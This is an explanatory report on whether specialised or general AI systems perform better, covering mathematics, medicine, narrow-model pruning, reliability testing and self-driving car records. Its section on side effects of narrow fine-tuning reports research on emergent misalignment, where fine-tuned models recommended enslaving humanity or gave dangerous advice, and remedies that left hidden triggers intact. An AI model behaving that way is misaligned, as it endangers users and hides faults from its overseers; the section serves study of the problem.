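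In mathematics, specialised systems led general ones for about a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's developers fine-tuned a network pretrained on code and mathematical text, using reinforcement learning to teach it to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

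In July 2025, general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points on that year's contest problems, enough for gold. They worked from the problems as ordinarily worded and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. Google gave its model some extra preparation in mathematics, but neither model was built for mathematics alone. The general models were newer and probably much larger than the specialised ones, so this isn't a fair test of training breadth either.

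AlphaProof had one advantage in reliability, because Lean checked every proof it returned and so guaranteed that the proof was correct, whereas a proof in ordinary language may contain an error that only an expert would notice. A general model that writes its proofs in Lean gets the same advantage, since it comes from the checker rather than from narrow training.

### Medicine

Some specialised medical systems, such as Google's MedGemma, are general models with further training on medical text. Others, such as OpenEvidence, are products for doctors that search medical articles and guidelines and base their answers on what they find. The model inside such a product may have had very broad training, and the product may be specialised mainly in its sources and instructions.

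Further medical training often adds little. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models appraise medical research papers, compares several medical models with the general models they were built from, so most differences in size and age are removed. MedGemma scored about the same as Gemma 3, and II-Medical-8B did significantly worse than Qwen3-8B. *HIVMedQA* (2025) reports that on questions about HIV care, medically fine-tuned models did no better than general ones, apart from MedGemma, which often ranked second. It suggests that training on narrow medical text makes a model less flexible with ambiguous cases. This is plausible because Zhu and colleagues saw similar losses after fine-tuning a model on a single subject, but the HIV test didn't examine the cause.

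Fine-tuned specialists have done even worse against the strongest general models. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical forums, using checklists based on verified doctors' advice. GPT-5.2 met 39.2% of the weighted criteria, while Baichuan M3, the best medical model and about the same age, met 25.6%. Baichuan M3 still beat many general models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%, so a buyer can't assume that a particular general model will beat a particular medical one. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, which might have favoured other OpenAI models.

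The difference is clearer in medical imaging. According to *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), specialist models often did better on the type of image they were trained on, such as X-rays, while general models were a reasonable alternative for rare types. This resembles the results with robots, where narrow training improved performance on the practised task but worsened it on unfamiliar ones.

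#### Clinical search tools

Products that search the medical literature have done much better than fine-tuned models. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested four such products and 20 recent language models on 100 cases based on real questions doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four search products had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

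Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Every system did worse on the variants, but the clinical tools were more accurate than the general models and their performance dropped less.

Part of the clinical tools' lead came from better instructions. When Wu and colleagues asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already had carefully written instructions. As a group, the clinical tools beat the four best general models whatever the instructions.

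In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The doctors rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, completeness and two measures of sourcing. Its win rate on accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against GPT-5.5, it won 45% of comparisons and lost 15%, and the doctors rated the rest about equal. All three general models could search the web, so access to sources can't be the whole explanation. OpenEvidence may have chosen better sources or written answers in a form that suits doctors.

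The study has serious weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, the main set of questions came from its own users, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. The doctors typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, which is hardly enough to check a long answer.

Vishwanath and colleagues had found the opposite earlier in 2026, with general models beating OpenEvidence and other clinical tools. Feng and colleagues point out that the questions in that study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, and that twelve doctors from one institution graded the answers. In both studies, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of tool that won. Doctors may take different questions to each tool, and each developer can use its users' questions to improve its product. But OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench, a set of questions published by OpenAI,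 by a smaller margin of 14 points on accuracy.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking depends on the kind of question. It tested ten systems on Chinese-language material. On multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, every system got at least 311 of 319 right. The other two parts required written answers, one to clinical questions and the other to laboratory reports with no question attached. The three systems with the highest totals received the following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

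| | Baichuan-M4 (medical) | OpenEvidence (medical) | Kimi-K3 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated clinical question | 0.658 | 0.363 | 0.442 |
| Laboratory report only | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.345 |
| All questions | 0.563 | 0.449 | 0.446 |

OpenEvidence scored highest of the ten systems on laboratory reports but ranked seventh on stated questions. Baichuan-M4 came first overall but had the lowest score for recommending what to do about a laboratory report. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class, because they tested only two and had to use OpenEvidence through its website.

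The NOHARM results are probably the best guide for a doctor with a clinical question, since no maker of a clinical tool supplied the cases. They favour the clinical tools, but they are weak evidence about the effect of training breadth, because a developer could give a general model the same sources and instructions.

### Data that general models lack

Hospitals also need predictions about their own patients, such as who will return within 30 days. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a family of models called Lang1 to make such predictions. They pretrained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then fine-tuned them on five tasks, including predicting deaths, lengths of stay and refused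 insurance claims.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter Lang1 model beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%.

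The models on both sides were fine-tuned, so the comparison comes close to isolating the benefit of pretraining on hospital records. But nearly nine-tenths of Lang1's pretraining text came from the internet, so it wasn't strictly a narrow model. Fine-tuning it on several of the hospital's tasks together also improved its performance on others, which is positive transfer.

Fine-tuning alone can make a model outperform a stronger general one. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that was trained on patient records to predict what happened next. It did substantially better than the original gpt-oss-120b and slightly better than GPT-5. The small lead over GPT-5 could easily disappear with a newer general model.

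#### Sorting regulations

Sorting documents into fixed categories suits a small specialised model because the task is narrow, a company may repeat it millions of times, and the company's past decisions supply the training data. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compare general models with a small model from RegGenome, a company that classifies financial regulations. RegGenome both developed the small model and ran the comparison.

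On anti-money-laundering rules, the specialist beat the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points, a reported relative gain of 38%, which implies scores of about 58% for the specialist and 42% for Gemini. On cryptocurrency rules, the lead was 21 points, or 72%, which implies scores of about 50% and 29%. The specialist also cost one-eightieth as much to run. It had learned the company's categories from examples, while the general models had to apply them from instructions. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a general model on the same examples, or use one newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

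Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop also claim that leading general models give different answers to identical questions "up to 100 times as often" as the specialist. They base this on mean absolute difference, which averages how far apart two sets of numbers are, and cosine distance, which measures the angle between them. Neither generally counts how often answers change. If a model's confidence in a category moves from 0.90 to 0.80, the mean absolute difference rises although the answer stays the same. The measures would track how often answers change only if the numbers stood for the chosen categories themselves.

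Even a true ratio of 100 wouldn't show a buyer how often either model changes its answer. The rates could be 1% and 0.01%, a difference that hardly matters, or 50% and 0.5%, which matters a great deal. "Up to" also means that the figure is the largest gap, and when one model almost never changes its answer, a tiny difference in its rate can make the ratio much larger.

The specialist's consistency may also have little to do with its training. A company that runs a model on its own computers can configure it to give the same output for the same input every time, which hosted services seldom guarantee. A general model that anyone can download could be configured the same way. Consistency also doesn't ensure accuracy, and the specialist was apparently consistently wrong on a large share of documents.

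### Chess and proteins

In chess, a specialist program built from scratch still plays far better than general language models. The leading program, Stockfish, evaluates positions with a small neural network trained only on chess, and searches millions of positions per second. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament that Google held for general language models in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated that o3 played at about 1200 on the usual rating scale, the level of a casual club player. Carlsen is rated above 2800, and Stockfish easily beats every human. General models have improved since then, but a gap that large is unlikely to have closed.

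Dedicated systems also lead in predicting protein shapes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from known protein sequences and structures, and predicts the position of each atom in a molecule. A general agent that needs a structure normally runs such a program as a tool.

Both tasks have plenty of suitable data and a clear measure of success. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, and the rules determine the winner. Neither task requires a model to understand requests in ordinary language. Broad training helped least for languages that already had enough text of their own, and the same seems to be true of tasks like these, which have enough data of their own.

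### Why strong narrow models are hard to make

For most language tasks, nobody has built a specialist as capable as the best general models by training it only on the task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, examine two possible reasons. Some skills may build on others that only broad training teaches, and a general model may not store a skill in one place where developers could extract it.

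#### Skills that build on other skills

The first experiment used an artificial task with strings of 0s and 1s. In a small version, skill A is to say whether the first two digits contain an odd number of 1s, and skill B is to do the same for the third and fourth. The combined task is to do this for all four digits. For 1011, the answer to A is odd, the answer to B is even, and the combined answer is odd. A network that has learned A and B can do the combined task just by combining the two answers.

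The real experiment used 64 digits and four simple skills, each depending on a different set of four digits. The combined task depended on all 16 of those digits. Extra digits indicated which task to do, but the network had to learn from examples which positions mattered.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task within two billion examples. The successful networks usually needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion.

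The combined task is so hard to learn by itself because getting partway to the solution doesn't improve accuracy. A network that uses 15 of the right 16 digits still guesses correctly only half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Learning the simple skills first replaces the one large search with four small ones, and the results are then easy to combine.

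Networks with two hidden layers also learned the combined task faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19). This fits the idea that the first layer computes the simple answers and the second combines them.

The result shows that broad training can be necessary in practice for a narrow skill. It is not known how often this happens outside the laboratory. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a wide range of text. The simple skills were also exact components of the combined one. If real skills work the same way, a coding model might need to learn arithmetic and English, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs Roman history.

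#### Skills that are hard to cut out

A developer could instead train a general model and then prune it, which means removing the parts the narrow task doesn't need. The simplest way is to measure how much the loss on that task changes when each neuron is removed, then delete the neurons that matter least.

Michaud and colleagues tried pruning networks that had learned two unrelated combined tasks of the same kind, aiming to keep one task and remove the other. Performance on the wanted task usually fell quickly as they deleted neurons, though a little retraining could restore it. In many networks, the unwanted task could also partly recover, because the two tasks shared neurons. In others, the tasks were separate enough for pruning to remove one of them. Whether the tasks were separate could depend solely on the random numbers with which training began.

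They got cleaner results by first training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty added to the loss:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

Each group g contains all the parameters attached to one neuron. The penalty is the sum of the groups' sizes, and training can reduce it by shrinking whole groups to zero. This tends to remove neurons that contribute nothing to the wanted task but keeps useful ones, because losing them would raise the loss. In the network studied most closely, the penalty allowed heavier pruning, and performance on the unwanted task no longer recovered at any pruning level.

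They then compared pruning with two other ways of making a small specialist: training it from scratch, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. In recognising handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and less training data than either alternative.

For predicting Python code, pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta, and briefly retraining it took much less data than building a model of the same size from scratch or by distillation. This comparison excludes the enormous amount of text Meta had already used to train Llama, so the narrow model that needed the least new data still depended on a broad one.

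After moderate retraining, deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. The model apparently has no distinct set of Python neurons, though better pruning methods might find one. Michaud and colleagues also didn't check whether the pruned digit and Python models had lost their other skills, so some of these "narrow" models may have remained fairly general.

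How capable narrow models can eventually become depends on what makes general models capable. If general models rely mostly on many separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. If they rely on one general method of solving problems, an equally strong narrow model may need most of what the general model has. The pruning results are consistent with both explanations.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

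Fine-tuning a general model avoids learning from scratch, but it can change behaviour far outside the chosen task. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended enslaving humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

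They also trained a model on the same flawed code with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a class on computer security. This model showed almost no misalignment on the selected questions, which suggests that the apparent bad intent mattered more than the code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the innocent version was also significantly more misaligned than the original model, and the paper's own ratings don't consistently differ between the two versions.

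#### How common is it?

Replications have found very different rates of misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The paper suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity for it. But Llama-3.3-70B is about a third of that size, so its result is hard to reconcile with a general size threshold.

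Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure misalignment. They usually have another language model score the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate for identical answers changes substantially with the choice of judge or cut-off score. A single rate can also lump together bad intentions and a general loss of ability. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one.

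The effect also varies across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict, with partial success, which questions would later bring out misaligned answers. A developer who tests only a few questions could therefore miss the problem.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping in time prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Where developers couldn't stop partway, a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules on one task, and no strong run was better aligned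 without also having a higher training loss. These results suggest that developers may have to give up a little performance on the narrow task to reduce misalignment.

Other methods act on a model that is already misaligned. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, in this case one associated with honesty. It reduced the rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, which is still too high for most uses. Retraining on good examples appeared to work almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in answer length, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

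A remedy can also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work in which three methods already in commercial use lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but particular triggers, including some harmless prompts, still produced them. Similarly, early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed it in another.

Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so they don't suggest that fine-tuning on correct examples of refunds or tax forms would make a model advocate enslaving people. The more realistic danger is a training set whose flaws nobody has noticed, such as years of support conversations in which staff misled customers. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore have reason to test a fine-tuned specialist model outside its field,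 even if they intend to use it for only one job.

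## How much testing does each added task require?

If a developer has to show separately that a system is reliable at each task, the testing grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, even if the tasks don't interfere with each other. Showing that a system fails at one task less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, so doing the same for 100 tasks takes about 300,000. Developers can save some of this work by counting evidence about one task towards another, but that is safe only if the tasks fail in similar ways.

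### The rule of three

If a system fails at a task with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 0.1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

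The 3/n rule used above for the GEN-1 robots comes from setting the chance of a clean run to 5% and solving for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the system fails once during the test, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 attempts instead of 3,000.

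By this standard, most published tests of AI agents show very little about any single task. GPT-6 Astra passed an office workflow on all 20 attempts, but its true failure rate on that workflow could still be as high as about 14%.

Systems that are reliable enough can also often fail the test. One that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. If a system handles 100 tasks, each with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted rate, about 26 of them will have at least one failure in their 3,000 attempts. The developer then has to hold back those tasks or test them for longer, even though the system meets the requirement on all of them.

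Tasks that the system handles too unreliably can also pass the test. If all 100 tasks had failure rates exactly at the 0.1% limit, about five would pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake below 5% takes about 7,600 clean attempts per task, or 760,000 in all. The number of attempts needed to test tasks separately can therefore grow slightly faster than the number of tasks.

### Why pooling the tasks doesn't solve the problem

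Drawing 3,000 requests from the system's ordinary mix of work and testing them together takes less effort than testing each task separately, but the result is an average that can hide a task that fails often. Each task counts in proportion to its share of use, so a task that makes up 1% of use and fails 10% of the time adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If everything else fails 0.05% of the time, the overall rate is about 0.15%. With a million requests a month, that one task would cause about 1,000 of the 1,500 or so failures, and anyone who used the system only for that task would see it fail one time in ten.

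The same arithmetic shows that a good pooled result is weak evidence about a rare task. If the overall failure rate is below r, a task that makes up a share w of use could still have a failure rate of up to r/w. After 3,000 pooled attempts without a failure, r is 0.1%, so the limit for a task with a 1% share is 10%. About 30 of those attempts were on that task, and the rule of three gives the same 10% limit from those 30 alone, so the other 2,970 do not lower it. A task with a 0.01% share would probably not come up in the test at all.

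The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If the weak task grows from 1% of use to 20%, the rate rises from 0.15% to about 2%.

Pooling is reasonable when only the total number of failures matters and all failures are about equally serious. A company that insures a fleet of delivery robots may not care which errand led to a claim. Pooling is a poor method when a rare task has the worst failures, as with an office agent that mostly drafts emails but occasionally sends a payment.

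### Targets in aviation and industry

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a target that Rabanser and colleagues cite as an example for AI agents. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SIL) for equipment such as a chemical reactor's emergency shutdown system. Each level has separate failure limits for functions that operate only when needed and those that run continuously. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each limit.

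| Target | Most dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, when needed | 1 in 10 uses | 30 uses |
| SIL 2, when needed | 1 in 100 uses | 300 uses |
| SIL 3, when needed | 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| SIL 4, when needed | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| SIL 4, continuous | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million hours |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

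Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this classic argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate after release from the falling rate during debugging. Butler and Finelli found that these models also need far too much testing to predict such low rates.

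The other way is to run several separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem, and proving that they haven't would take about as much testing as the method was supposed to save. Two language models trained on much the same text are even less likely to fail independently.

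Aviation regulators wanted aircraft systems to cause less than one catastrophic accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each failure less than once per billion flight hours. An aircraft with a thousand such failures would need a limit ten times stricter on each one to be equally safe overall. Adding dangerous tasks can therefore raise both the number of tests and the standard that each task has to meet.

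Regulators apply the numerical targets to whole systems and set rules for how developers specify, write and check the software, rather than expecting anyone to run it for three billion hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least some cases, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are fairly modest. These positions are compatible because a few thousand tests can support a claim of one failure in a thousand, but not one in a billion.

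### Ways to test less

The figure of 300,000 attempts is based on the assumption that results on one task provide no evidence about any other, which is usually too pessimistic. Suppose each successful attempt on a similar task counts as a fifth of an attempt on the task itself. With 100 similar tasks, each task gets partial credit for attempts on the other 99, so a developer would need only about 144 attempts per task, or 14,400 in total. The size of this reduction depends on the fraction assumed, and nobody can know the right fraction without seeing how often the tasks fail together. Korniak and colleagues' robot policy usually failed to pick up the wine bottle, and evidence from other objects would have been badly misleading about its performance on that one.

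Tasks may also share a component. If a hundred office tasks use the same payment software, its developer can test that software thoroughly once, assuming no task uses it in a way the tests didn't cover. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 because it reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so one number became too large for the space reserved for it. Testing a shared component once is harder with neural networks, because they seldom have separate parts for separate tasks.

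Simulation lets a developer run millions of attempts, but they are evidence only about failures that the simulator can reproduce. If it never shows a flooded road realistically, more simulated driving won't reveal how a car behaves in a flood. Simulation works better for examining known dangers. Waymo, a self-driving car company, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results assume that the other people involved would have behaved as they do in the simulation.

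A developer can also release a system in stages, first to a few users or places and then more widely, and collect evidence from real use. This gives realistic trials at little extra cost, but it exposes the first users to failures that testing might have prevented. The evidence is useful only if someone notices the failures and the early conditions resemble the later ones. An update can make the earlier record less relevant, since the new version may fail differently.

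### How many miles are enough?

Self-driving cars provide the most evidence from staged release. Before that release began, RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the report used the rule of three to calculate that showing a lower rate would take 3 / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. Paddock told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

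More common events take much less driving to test. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough. In a discussion of the study among safety engineers, Peter Bishop put the distance needed to match human crash rates at about a million miles. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as people do. A million miles in dry suburbs provide little evidence about night driving in heavy rain. If a developer wants separate evidence for each combination of road and weather, the total distance grows with the number of combinations, just as it grows with the number of tasks.

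### Waymo's record

Developers of driverless cars limit this problem by restricting the roads, places and weather in which the cars are designed to drive, known as their operational design domain. Regulators can write these limits into a permit. In 2018, California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit allowed day and night testing within a marked area, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, including in fog.

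Waymo then widened the domain gradually. It announced its first million miles without a human driver in early 2023 and had driven 271.3 million such miles by June 2026. In late 2025 it served five cities, and California approved a much larger area that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later it operated in 13 areas and used freeways in five of them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

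Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. These are the figures up to June 2026, for crashes on ordinary streets regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

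The methods come from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. The first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 85% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. A second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into eleven types. Waymo also publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

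The advantage is too large for small errors in the human estimates to explain. But the averages combine very different situations. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo leaves out freeways and doesn't test for a difference in deaths alone, because it has driven too few miles for either. It has now driven nearly RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure would be enough only if there had been no deaths.

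There is also much less evidence for any single city. Three of the five areas had no serious crashes, so the rule of three applies to them.

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

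Human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the distance Waymo has driven in Atlanta without a serious crash. The absence of serious crashes therefore isn't enough by itself to show that Waymo is safer there, though its much lower rate of injury crashes is further evidence. Most people would also expect Waymo's success in Los Angeles to carry over to Atlanta to some extent. That is reasonable for two cities with similar streets, but less so for a new type of road.

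#### Freeways and floods

Waymo's cars failed in a new way on freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo imposed restrictions and lifted them after taking new precautions, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June.

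The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 6 November, another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo soon stopped using them nationwide. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) explains that, to return, Waymo has to show the department that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is in effect a separate test for tasks that the overall crash rate barely measures.

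Bad weather caused similar trouble. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo excluded more places and weather conditions with a risk of flooding from its service, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A month later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering floodwater, SFist (2026) reported. Restricting where and when a system operates is a quick remedy, but it works only if the operator can predict where the dangerous conditions will occur.

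The closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall caused no injuries or collisions, so they count as ordinary safe driving in a table of crashes. An average crash rate can therefore look very good while a car repeatedly fails at a particular task, especially if luck or the car's other abilities prevent collisions.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software sometimes treated a stopped car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

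Waymo thought this was enough and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Waymo cars passed more stopped buses in Austin in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy had failed, because most known violations came after the remedy.

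Unlike the failures on freeways, this one affected a task the cars already handled. It shows why a good record with old software can't be assumed to carry over to new software. If the engineers changed the predictions to cope with freeways or new cities, the failure is an example of added scope harming an old skill, but Waymo's filing gives no reason for the change.

#### Why the record can't isolate scope

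Allowing a self-driving car to use freeways can make it worse on city streets only if engineers change the software to handle freeways and the change harms its city driving. Testing for this would require comparing software developed with and without freeway driving on the same city streets.

Waymo's public record can't provide that comparison, because the software, the vehicles and the mix of roads all changed together. Waymo's rate of injury crashes rose from 0.41 per million miles in the first study to 0.67 in the latest figures, but this doesn't by itself show that the service became less reliable as it expanded. The estimated human rate for the same driving also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, partly because the cars were driving in different places and partly because the researchers had changed how they adjust for location. Waymo's rate was 85% below the human rate in the first study and 82%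 below it in the latest figures, a small change that could have many causes.

Waymo also combines all its software releases in its published rates. Separating them would make each result less certain, because each would be based on fewer miles, but this matters less as the fleet grows. To show that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a single release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so the whole fleet could cover that distance in less than a month. Collecting enough evidence about rare tasks, such as stopping for school buses, would take much longer.

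### Tesla's wider domain

Tesla chose almost the opposite approach. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software works on most American roads, including freeways and streets in cities that Tesla hasn't specially prepared for, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. This lets Tesla collect data from billions of miles in varied conditions, but the crash rate measures the software and the driver together.

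Suppose one car's driving software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the driver corrects 99.9% of them. A second car's software makes one every 10,000 miles, but its driver has become less attentive and corrects only 99%. Both cars crash once per million miles, even though the second car's software makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes. To judge whether the software could drive alone, one would need to know how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

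In late 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with the supervised software, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. This is encouraging evidence about supervised driving, but it doesn't show that the cars would be equally safe unsupervised. Some of the difference may also arise because Teslas are newer than the average car and their drivers choose when to switch the software on.

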